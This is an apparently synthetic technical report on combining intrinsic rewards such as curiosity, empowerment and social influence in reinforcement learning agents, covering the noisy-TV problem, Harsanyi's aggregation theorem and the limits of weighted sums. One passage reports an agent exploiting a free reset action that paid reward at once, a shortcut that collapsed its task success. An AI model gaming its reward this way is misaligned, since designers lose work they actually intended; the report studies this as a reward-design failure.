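# Combining several intrinsic rewards in one agent: whether curiosity, mastery and social drives can be added without one dominating

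## Intrinsic rewards, and what it means for one to dominate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the reward accumulated from some moment onwards, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return. Usually a designer defines the reward for a particular task, such as points for a video game. The program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own learning, its control over its surroundings or its relations with other agents, rather than from success at an assigned task.

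A drive is a lasting tendency to seek one kind of intrinsic reward. Examples include curiosity, mastery (the drive to control outcomes or improve skills) and the various social drives. A designer can give one agent several drives, but the agent can take only one action at a time, so it needs a rule for combining the rewards to choose what to do. Most designers add the rewards together. The usual worry about this is that one drive will dominate, but people can mean quite different things by "dominate".

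One more term comes first. Most algorithms shrink rewards that lie far in the future, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that the agent maximises as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.01%.

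The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less firm than the definition suggests. The phrase "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without a reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argued that no computational feature distinguishes such motivation from hunger. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those for food, so being internal doesn't set intrinsic rewards apart. Rewarded behaviours vary in how directly they bear on evolutionary success, along a continuum from eating, which bears on it closely, to play, which does so only remotely.

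They supported this with a search for the best reward function. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes and could eat only from a box it had just opened. Its fitness was the number of meals it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 candidate reward functions favoured opening boxes as well as eating. An agent with that reward spent the first half of its life finding and opening boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. The same search had produced both a reward for opening boxes, which seems intrinsic, and a reward for eating, which seems extrinsic.

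Such a search selects only for the environments it includes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched over weighted drives for four simple events (seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and toggling a door or box). Training with the selected reward worked better than training with the task reward alone, even on a puzzle absent from the search. Metoyer then added a free action that reset all four needs and gave reward at once. On one of the original puzzles, the agent's success rate, averaged over training, fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

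### Five intrinsic rewards

A novelty reward is larger for states the agent has seen less often. The formula is $r = -\log p(s')$, where $p(s')$ is the share of past observations that were of $s'$, the state the agent has just reached. With natural logarithms, the reward is 4.6 for entering a room that accounts for 1% of the agent's visits and 0.7 for one that accounts for half of them.

Prediction error, or surprise, rewards the agent for outcomes that its model considered unlikely. The reward is $r = -\log \hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $\hat P$ is the model's estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. If the model gives a door a 90% chance of opening, the agent receives 0.1 when it opens and 2.3 when it sticks. For agents that see images, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used the squared distance between the predicted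 and actual features of the next image, which corresponds to the same formula under a simple assumption about the spread of the errors.

Information gain rewards the agent for changes in its model, with $r = D_{KL}(\hat P_t \,\|\, \hat P_{t+1})$. Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\hat P_t$ and $\hat P_{t+1}$ are the model's estimates before and after the observation. The thousandth toss of a fair coin is as surprising as the first, but it hardly changes the estimate, so the reward is almost zero.

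Empowerment is the usual measure of mastery. It pays for being where actions make a difference:

$$r = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached, $A$ is its next action and $S'$ is the state after that. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $S'$, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the actions. A junction with four corridors to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. The empowerment drops to zero if all four corridors lead to the same room or if chance alone determines the room.

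Social rewards have no standard form. A well-known one, by Jaques and colleagues in 2019, pays an agent for its causal effect on what others do:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} D_{KL}\big(p(a_j \mid a_i, s) \,\|\, p(a_j \mid s)\big)$$

The first distribution describes what neighbour $j$ does given the action that agent $i$ took, and the second averages over the actions that $i$ might have taken instead. An agent earns a reward if its signal makes a neighbour turn back, but nothing if the neighbour would have turned back anyway. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula does not measure whether the influence benefits anyone. That paper's framework lets a designer choose whose empowerment the agent maximises, and choosing someone else's gives something closer to concern for others.

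### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for prediction error has an incentive to keep watching a television that shows random pictures, because no amount of training makes the next picture predictable and so the reward never runs out. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) states that once the agent's model is accurate, the average surprise of an action equals the entropy (the randomness) of its outcome. A surprise-seeking agent that has finished learning therefore chooses the actions with the most random outcomes.

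Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games. One version, which never saw the score during training, outscored a random player in 75% of them. But when they put a television in a 3D maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some runs still reached the goal. According to *CIG* (2026), this kind of television is the worst case for a curiosity-driven agent, because the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, so it can produce surprise on demand.

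Novelty has the same weakness, according to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), because a noisy region keeps producing observations the agent has never seen. The usual remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's world model instead of prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method of this kind but describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem. In the tests of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), rewarding raw prediction error failed completely when part of the world was random. Rewarding the one-step drop in error, a crude version of the remedy, did better, but the agent's world model still had a higher mean error (2.94) than that of an agent that moved at random (2.35).

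Exact information gain should be immune to the noisy TV problem, since it goes to zero as the model's estimates settle. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) nevertheless lists the noisy TV as a classic failure of systems that seek information gain. The disagreement is probably about terminology, since authors also use "information gain" for rough approximations they compute from prediction errors.

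An agent that seeks empowerment can also get stuck. It has no reason to watch static on a screen, because static gives it no control. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it could indefinitely flip a switch that has a great many settings, because each setting has its own predictable result. A curious agent would learn the settings and lose interest.

### Why designers combine drives

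As the last comparison suggests, the main reason to combine drives is that where one keeps an agent stuck, another may offer no reward for staying. Drives can also complement each other. An agent can compute its empowerment only if it knows what its actions do, so it does badly if it seeks empowerment before it has learned this. Gruaz and colleagues found that such an agent stayed in familiar places, because a region it knew nothing about looked like a region it could not control. Rewards for novelty and information gain would push it out. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combined information gain with empowerment for this reason, trying both a sum and a product. Empowerment may also add something that the other drives lack, since *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* argues that seeking novelty and information does not by itself yield the kind of understanding that supports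 action.

A theoretical result strengthens the case against single drives. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set learning aside and asked what a perfect maximiser of each reward would do. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display off for good, and playing, which keeps the display running. The display shows colours that come up at random and digits that respond to the buttons, all by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

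Inspecting is the informative choice. An agent that has inspected could write out, from the known rule, everything the display might have shown. An agent that skipped inspection can never recover the answer by waiting, because any finite silence fits both a late alarm and no alarm. Yet the optimal policies for three common rewards skip it:

- A count-based novelty bonus favours the display, which keeps producing varied observations, whenever the agent plans over 64 steps or more.
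- Prediction error favours the display's random colours at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment favours the display because its digits respond to the buttons.

Information gain does better, because its optimal policies inspect at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. It fails only in the limit of an infinite horizon without discounting, where every policy collects the same two bits in total, so the reward favours neither choice.

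These statements are about exact optima, which trained agents rarely reach. Viteri and colleagues did not test mixtures either, but in their example, prediction error and empowerment with a shared discount factor have exactly the same best policies, namely all those that never inspect. Any sum of the two with positive weights therefore has those same best policies. Adding drives fixes a failure only if at least one of them rewards what the others miss, and rewards it enough to outweigh them. Here that means adding information gain with a large enough weight.

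The question of how much is enough is partly arithmetic, so this report uses a small example from here on. An agent has 10 hours to divide among three activities. An hour of exploring yields 3 units of curiosity reward, an hour of practising yields 2 units of mastery reward, and an hour of company yields 1 unit of social reward. If the agent spends $e$, $p$ and $c$ hours on these activities, with $e + p + c = 10$, its reward vector (the list of rewards, one per drive) is $(3e, 2p, c)$.

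### Three senses of domination

The claim that curiosity dominates in an agent with several drives could be about the reward values the learning algorithm receives, the agent's behaviour after training, or what the designer wanted.

Signal dominance means that one reward supplies most of the variation from which the agent learns, whatever weights the designer chose. A tester can check for this by recording every weighted reward over the same stretch of behaviour and comparing their standard deviations. Variation matters more than size here, because a reward of 100 at every step doesn't help the agent choose between actions if those actions cannot change how long the episode lasts. If they can, even a constant reward is a strong signal. Burda and colleagues note that one point per step for staying alive is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout. Comparing standard deviations can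 mislead, because a reward can also vary for reasons that no action affects. A careful tester would check how much each drive's expected return differs between the available actions.

Behavioural dominance means that the trained agent serves one drive and leaves the others at or near their minimum. The direct test is to measure each drive's return under the trained policy and compare it with the least that drive could get and the most it gets when an agent trains on it alone. A second test is to remove one drive, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Curiosity dominates if removing it changes the behaviour completely while removing mastery and the social drive changes nothing.

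Singh and colleagues in effect ran a removal test. Their second agent foraged in three dead-end corridors for worms it could see only when standing on them. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The reward had two terms, one for having just eaten and one for taking actions it had not taken recently from its current position. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the exploratory term. With both terms, the agent ate about 409 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. With the eating term alone, it ate about one, because it got stuck where its faulty model predicted food. An agent that moved at random ate 61. They gave no figure for removing the eating term, but argued that the agent would then eat only as a result of exploring. So neither drive dominated this agent's behaviour, although the exploratory weight was nearly seven times the eating weight.

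Removing one drive at a time can mislead when two drives overlap. If novelty and surprise push the agent the same way, removing either one may change nothing, so it could look as if neither matters, even though removing both would change the agent's behavior. Running the direct test as well is safer.

In the remaining sense, one drive dominates because the designer intends it to take priority. A robot with a nearly empty battery should charge before it explores, so it is not a fault if charging wins. Testing for intended priority requires a standard from outside the agent. The designer can write down the intended order before training, then see which drive the agent serves when two conflict, such as when its battery is low and it is next to an unexplored corridor. The charging drive may be inactive for most of the robot's life and contribute little to the overall variation in reward, so a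 drive can have intended priority without dominating the reward signal. A balanced signal also does not guarantee balanced behaviour, because an agent maximising a weighted sum can devote all its time to one activity even when the rewards are on the same scale.

All three senses of dominance are about drives. Pareto dominance, a term from economics that is common in this literature, is a relation between policies. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it serves at least one drive better and none worse, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy Pareto-dominates it. The similar terms cause confusion, because a Pareto-optimal policy can still serve one drive and neglect the others.

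Viteri and colleagues use "strictly dominated" in a special sense. A policy is strictly dominated if another policy's experience could reproduce everything the first would have observed, but not the reverse. In one of their examples, an agent faces two unknown bits. Its first action reveals one of them, and it learns nothing more after that. If it reads the first bit with probability $s$, its remaining errors about the two bits are $(1-s)/2$ and $s/2$. Lowering one error always raises the other, so no policy dominates any other, even the policy with $s = 1$, which knows the first bit perfectly and can only guess the second. If the two bits are treated as the objects of two drives, that policy is Pareto-optimal even though it serves only the first drive.

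### When the drives agree

Whether domination does harm depends on how much the drives differ in the behavior they reward. Gruaz and colleagues measured this for six intrinsic rewards. They generated 50 environments of 100 states, each with four rooms joined by corridors: one that was easy to enter, one with exits to everywhere, one where actions had random results, and an ordinary one. In each environment, an agent moved at random for 10,000 steps while the program computed all six rewards at every step.

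While the agent was still learning its surroundings, surprise, information gain and the maximum occupancy principle (surprise plus a bonus for varied actions) correlated with one another at 0.87 or higher. Novelty correlated at about 0.7 with a reward for reaching rare and isolated places. Correlations between the two groups stayed below 0.5. Empowerment correlated negatively with all the other rewards.

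In a mixture of surprise and information gain, signal dominance by either would probably do little harm at first. Both rise when the agent tries something unfamiliar, and in separate runs both produced agents that discovered states quickly and built accurate models. A mixture of empowerment and surprise is riskier. While the agent is still learning, much of what raises one lowers the other, so whichever supplies the larger signal will tend to suppress the other.

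Two highly correlated rewards can still produce very different behaviour. In the same study, agents that sought surprise ended up spending much of their time in the random room, a small version of the noisy TV problem, while agents that sought information gain explored everything and then drifted towards random behaviour as the reward ran out. The correlation came from a wandering agent that was still learning. An agent that maximises a reward seeks out the places where it is highest, and those can be the places where two similar rewards differ. Anyone who relies on agreement between drives should therefore check it again on the trained policy.

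Mixtures can also work when the drives are less alike. Gruaz and colleagues also trained agents on weighted sums of novelty and information gain, which were only moderately correlated. Across 135 classes of environment, sums that gave information gain a weight of 0.5 or 0.75 did almost as well as the best single reward, or better, on each of three measures: discovering states, modelling the environment and visiting all states evenly. Adding any amount of novelty made agents visit states much more evenly than they did with information gain alone.

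### What a designer can add

"Adding the drives" can mean three operations. The simplest is to add the raw rewards at each step. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) computes a novelty score and a surprise score, sums them without weights, and adds the result to the task reward. The survey by Yu and colleagues gives the more common version, $r = \lambda r_{\text{int}} + (1 - \lambda) r_{\text{ext}}$, in which a coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. The weights multiply the rewards in their original units, so a drive with large reward values can outweigh one with a large coefficient.

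A designer can also transform each reward before adding them together. Burda and colleagues, who had only one reward to treat, divided their curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum, to keep its scale steady while the agent learned. With several rewards, dividing each by its own standard deviation changes their relative sizes, while dividing the total by a single number does not. Other transformations shrink large rewards proportionally more than small ones, so that the tenth unit counts for less than the first.

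The remaining operation adds action values. An action value, written $Q(s, a)$, is the return an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later rewards. If every drive's values describe the same policy and share a discount factor, adding them gives the same answer as adding the raw rewards, because an expected sum is the sum of the expectations. If each drive has its own learner, the results differ, because the sum counts future rewards from different policies and the agent can follow only one. For example, the curiosity learner's value for turning left assumes that the agent will go on to explore, while the social learner's value for the same turn assumes that it will go on to find company.

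## The weighted sum: the argument for it and what it cannot express

Designers usually add rewards with fixed weights, partly because most reinforcement learning algorithms accept only a scalar reward, a single number per step. Some researchers also defend the practice on principle. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that an agent could acquire every ability associated with intelligence by maximising one scalar reward in a rich enough environment. They held that a scalar reward can also represent goals with several parts, as "weighted combinations of objectives", and regarded methods built for several objectives as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise.

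A scalar can represent a weighted sum of drives, but whether drives should be combined that way is a separate question. The strongest argument for doing so comes from economics.

### Harsanyi's theorem with drives in place of persons

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group of people. He proved that, under a few premises, the observer's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Nothing in the proof requires them to be people, so drives can take their place and the agent can take the observer's. An outcome is then one whole lifetime of the agent, and a lottery is a set of possible lifetimes with a probability for each. Every policy produces a lottery. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, restate the premises for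 reinforcement learning, and for drives they come to this:

1. Each drive has a utility function that gives every lifetime a number, and a lottery serves the drive better if the average number is higher. Here the number is the drive's return, $G_i$.
2. The agent as a whole also ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function, $U$.
3. If two lotteries have the same average return for every drive, the agent is indifferent between them.

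It follows that there are fixed weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$U = \sum_i w_i G_i + b$$

The reasoning is short. By the indifference premise (number 3), the value of a lottery depends only on its list of average returns, so we can write the value as $f(x)$, where $x$ is the list. Now take two lotteries with lists $x$ and $y$, and let a biased coin choose the lottery with list $x$ with probability $p$. The average returns of the combined lottery are $px + (1-p)y$. By premise 2, its value is the average of the two values, so

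$$f(px + (1-p)y) = p f(x) + (1-p) f(y)$$

A function that satisfies this for every pair of lists and every $p$ has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Harsanyi's original theorem doesn't quite fit a learning agent. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and covers every lottery over them, whereas an agent may have infinitely many possible lifetimes and can bring about only the lotteries its environment allows. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem can fail under those conditions and prove a version that holds for rewards in reinforcement learning.

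This is a good argument for adding, because a designer who accepts the premises has no other option, however complicated the drives are. But it establishes only that weights exist. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that with the indifference premise alone, a weight may be zero or negative, so an agent that avoids company for its own sake satisfies every premise. The weights can't be negative if the agent must also rate one lottery at least as highly as another whenever it is at least as good for every drive. They are all above zero if, in addition, a gain for one drive without a loss for any other always counts as an improvement. Even then, a weight could be one in a million, and the agent would in practice ignore that drive.

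The weights also depend on units. A programmer who multiplies the curiosity reward by 1,000 must divide its weight by 1,000 to leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the general point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it expresses. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the given set of utility functions and need not be equal, whereas classical utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight.

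Mongin answered part of this objection with a theorem about a rule that must work for every possible set of utility functions. He added the premise that the ranking of two options depends only on their utilities, and derived a single set of weights for all cases. Equal weights still require a separate assumption of symmetry, and he treated comparing one person's utility with another's as a more delicate problem. That problem is at least as hard for drives. A designer who gives information gain and company equal weights needs some reason to treat one bit of information as equivalent to one unit of company, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

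### The axioms behind a single reward

Harsanyi's premises are about whole lifetimes, but an agent receives its reward one step at a time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which preferences a step-by-step reward can express. Their starting point was Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of every goal as the maximisation of the expected sum of a scalar reward. They proved that it holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms:

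- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
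- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they are enough for some scalar reward to exist. A programmer can set the reward for each step equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything the agent has ever done. The remaining axiom guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

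$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Combining several drives can make most of these axioms hard to satisfy. Completeness fails if the designer has no view on how much company would make up for a loss of mastery, which is different from being indifferent. The axiom about time excludes a taste for variety. For example, an agent might prefer company after an hour of exploring and exploring after an hour of company. Under the axiom, adding the same hour before two options can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward expresses this preference unless the agent's state records its last hour.

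Independence can fail when one drive has a required minimum. Suppose the goal is to maximise average curiosity while keeping the average social return at 4 or more. Plan A yields 6 units of curiosity and 4 of social return, and plan B yields 10 and 2. A is better because B misses the minimum. Now suppose each plan has a one-half chance of being replaced by plan C, which yields no curiosity and 10 units of social return. The averages become (3, 7) for A and (5, 6) for B. Both now meet the minimum, so B is better because it yields more curiosity. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that constrained goals can violate independence, and a similar one to show that they can violate continuity.

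Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that most of an animal's drives serve to keep something within bounds rather than maximise it. Body temperature and acidity, for example, have lethal limits. They accept that having many drives doesn't in itself rule out a scalar reward, since a fixed formula can turn the drives into one number and the state can include whatever makes their importance vary. But they argue that a scalar reward can't express the requirement that each drive reach a minimum.

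### Why the ten hours all go to one activity

In the ten-hour example, the reward vector is $(3e, 2p, c)$ for $e$ hours of exploring, $p$ of practising and $c$ of company. A weighted sum has the value

$$3w_1 e + 2w_2 p + w_3 c, \qquad e + p + c = 10$$

With equal weights of 1, an hour of exploring is worth 3, an hour of practising 2 and an hour of company 1. Each hour moved from practising to exploring adds 1 to the total, including the last, so the agent explores for all 10 hours and collects 30.

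Other weights only change which activity wins:

| Weights (curiosity, mastery, social) | Value of an hour (exploring, practising, company) | Best plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 10 hours exploring | 30 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 10 hours practising | 40 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 4 | 10 hours of company | 40 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | any split | 10 |

These are corner solutions. Each activity has a constant value per hour, so the best plan spends every hour on the activity with the highest value. A designer who wants more mastery might gradually raise its weight from 1 while leaving the others at 1. The agent's plan doesn't change until the weight reaches 1.5, and above that the agent stops exploring and practises for 10 hours. No setting of the weights makes a mix, such as six hours of exploring and four of practising, the only best plan.

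The weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1 put the drives on the same scale, so each can earn between 0 and 10. A balanced split is now optimal, but so is spending all 10 hours in company. Small changes in yield also break this tie. If the yield of exploring rises by 1%, from 3 to 3.03, an hour of it is worth 1.01 and the agent should explore for all 10 hours. If the yield falls by 1%, the agent should not explore at all. An agent that has to estimate the yields from experience will rarely get them right to within 1%, so estimation errors may well determine which drive gets all 10 hours.

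So the fault is in the objective, and no rescaling can fix it. But this depends on the yields being constant. If each further hour of an activity were worth less than the one before, the agent would have a reason to switch.

### A compromise that no weights favour

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise altogether. Suppose an agent can follow one of three deterministic policies, each of which always takes the same action in a given state. The explorer policy returns 10 units of curiosity and no company, or (10, 0). The company policy returns (0, 10). The commuter policy alternates between the two, loses time going back and forth, and returns (4, 4).

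With weight $w$ on curiosity and $1-w$ on company, the explorer policy scores $10w$, the company policy scores $10(1-w)$ and the commuter policy scores 4. Whatever $w$ is, the higher of the other two scores is at least 5, so the commuter policy never scores highest. Yet it is Pareto-optimal among the three, because each of the others is worse for one drive. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, make this objection to Silver and his co-authors. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. Where it curves inwards, as at (4, 4), no linear weights give the policies there the highest score.

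The objection changes if the agent may choose its policy at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of its life to choose between the explorer and company policies has average returns of (5, 5), which is better for both drives than the commuter policy's (4, 4). The commuter policy is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so it is correct for the weighted sum to rule it out, at least if average returns are what matter.

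Suppose the designer measures balance by the smaller of the two returns. The designer could average each return across lifetimes and then take the smaller average, which gives the coin toss 5 and the commuter policy 4. Or the designer could score each lifetime by its smaller return and then average the scores. Every lifetime under the coin toss has either no company or no curiosity, so the coin toss scores 0 and the commuter policy still scores 4. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. The first may suit the owner of a thousand robots who needs half of them exploring and half keeping people company. Someone with one robot would probably care about the second. A weighted sum gives the same result under both criteria, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the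 averages.

To escape Harsanyi's conclusion, a designer must give up one of his premises, and each of the two criteria gives up a different one. Utility of the averages satisfies the indifference premise but violates expected utility, because the explorer and company policies each score 0 while a coin toss between them scores 5. Average utility per lifetime satisfies expected utility but violates indifference, because a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 0 while a certain (5, 5) scores 5. The second violation seems easy to defend, since a designer who wants every agent to have some of everything has no reason to be indifferent between those two lotteries.

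### Reaching a balanced policy and selecting it

The coin toss is an example of a general result. Stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, make the set of attainable average returns convex, so every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses the geometry that explains this. A policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible visit frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each deterministic policy is at one of its corners.

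When an agent may randomise, the average returns it can achieve form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal point in a convex set maximises some weighted sum. The objection that weights can't reach certain Pareto-optimal policies therefore applies only when the agent must be deterministic or when the designer judges each lifetime separately.

But the weighted sum doesn't select the balanced policy either. At $w = 0.5$, the coin toss scores 5, but so do the explorer and company policies, which each neglect one drive completely. At any other weight, one of those pure policies scores highest. Hamidi and Deacon note that every objective based on a scalar reward has a deterministic optimum, whereas a goal with a floor may have only stochastic ones, such as foraging half the time. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will never return the coin toss, even when it is among the optimal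 policies.

Mixing policies also differs from averaging their actions. Abel and Ho describe a rat whose goal is either to reach a large cheese and a small blue one or to reach the same large cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal bends in a different direction to pick up the small piece. A rat that averages the two routes might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose a route avoids this, because the rat then follows that route to the end. A policy that randomises at each step can match the average returns of the coin toss, but in general it needs different probabilities in different states.

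A weighted sum doesn't always make the agent neglect a drive. If the commuter policy returned (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would win for every curiosity weight between 0.4 and 0.6, a range wide enough to tolerate errors in the weights. This could happen if one activity served both drives, such as exploring with a companion. A designer worried about domination can check whether the environment offers activities that beat a lottery over the extremes. If it does, a weighted sum may work well unchanged.

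### The reply to *Reward Is Enough*

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar reward is a special case of multiple objectives, whereas Silver and his co-authors had presented it as the general problem. A scalar is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists of any length also handles scalars, but a method for scalars can't handle longer lists. They add that a scalar can't represent strict priority, in which any gain for a higher drive outweighs every gain for a lower one.

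They also describe a practical advantage of keeping the rewards apart. An agent that observes each drive's reward separately, rather than only the sum, has a record of what each drive contributed. It can therefore learn about all the drives, including those that currently count for little, and adapt almost at once when priorities change. The record also helps people find out which trade-off led to a bad decision. These points are persuasive, but they don't count against adding, because a program can store the whole reward vector, learn a return for each drive and still choose its actions by a weighted sum.

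The biological part of the reply is less decisive. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have no single reward, since they must respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days. In brain regions that seem to represent value in a common currency, the exchange rate varies with the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. Hamidi and Deacon's concession applies here. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, one fixed reward function can assign more reward to food when hunger is high. A varying exchange rate therefore rules out constant weights but not a scalar reward.

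Silver and colleagues claimed that a scalar reward is enough for intelligence to arise, and Vamplew and colleagues concede this for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. Much of their argument is about whether people can write down a scalar that captures everything they care about. Vamplew and colleagues think specifying several rewards would usually be easier. Anyone combining drives has already specified several rewards, but still needs a rule for choosing between the drives.

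### What no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any scalar Markov reward. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a task and construct one if it does. Precup and Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward Is Enough*, which was published the same year.

Miura works through one of their examples, which can be restated with drives. An agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does. In each room it can explore or keep company, and the designer wants it to explore in one room and keep company in the other, no matter which is which. An agent that explores only in the first room and an agent that explores only in the second together earn the same total reward as an agent that always explores and an agent that never does. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both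 have higher value than both unacceptable ones. This holds for every Markov reward on the two rooms, including every weighted sum.

Setting a minimum and a maximum for the total reward solves the problem. If the agent receives 1 unit for each step of company, discounted at 0.9, constant company is worth 10 in total and no company is worth 0. Company in only one of the rooms is worth about 5.3 or 4.7, depending on which room comes first. Miura's solution uses two rewards to require a total between 2 and 8, which allows only the two acceptable policies.

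He proves that this method works for any set of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as an unacceptable one. A single reward with one threshold works only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches a mixture of unacceptable ones. The proof is of limited help to a designer of drives because it guarantees only that suitable rewards exist. There may be as many of them as there are unacceptable policies, and they need not resemble curiosity, mastery or any other drive the designer had in mind.

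Skalse and Abate start from the drives themselves. They ask when a rule for combining several rewards ranks all policies in the same order as some scalar Markov reward, and they prove that it does so only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes:

- strict priority between the rewards;
- maximising whichever reward has the lowest return;
- meeting as many thresholds as possible;
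- maximising one reward subject to a floor on another.

All of these are plausible ways to stop one drive from taking over, and by the theorem, no Markov reward can reproduce their rankings.

Requiring a reward to match the whole ranking is demanding. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can always make the desired policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and its choices depend only on the current state. In the example with three policies, a programmer could reward the agent for each action the commuter policy would take. But this reward would not be a weighted sum of curiosity and company, and the programmer would need to know the best policy in advance. Skalse and Abate insist on the full ranking because training rarely reaches the optimum, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

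Skalse and Abate's results depend on the reward being Markov. Silver and his co-authors had said that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5, and prove that a Markov reward can't express risk aversion of this kind. If the reward may depend on the whole history, however, the construction from the first four axioms applies and a suitable scalar exists. One also exists for average utility per lifetime when the utility is the smaller of two returns, but the program would have to keep running totals for both drives and reward the agent only when the smaller total rises. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the past the reward may take into account.

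### Weighted sums in two small environments

In theory, where the Pareto front curves inwards, a learner that maximises a weighted sum will find only the extremes. Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested this with ordinary task rewards in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning). In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Each treasure has one best route, so there are ten Pareto-optimal solutions.

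Shah and Jeewa compared three methods. The first learns separate action values for each objective and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. The second, the Chebyshev method, sets an ideal point slightly better than the best value seen for each objective. It multiplies an action's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, then chooses the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and tries to learn all the Pareto-optimal solutions in one run. They trained each weighted method for 400,000 steps at each of 11 settings, from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other in steps of 0.1, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds.

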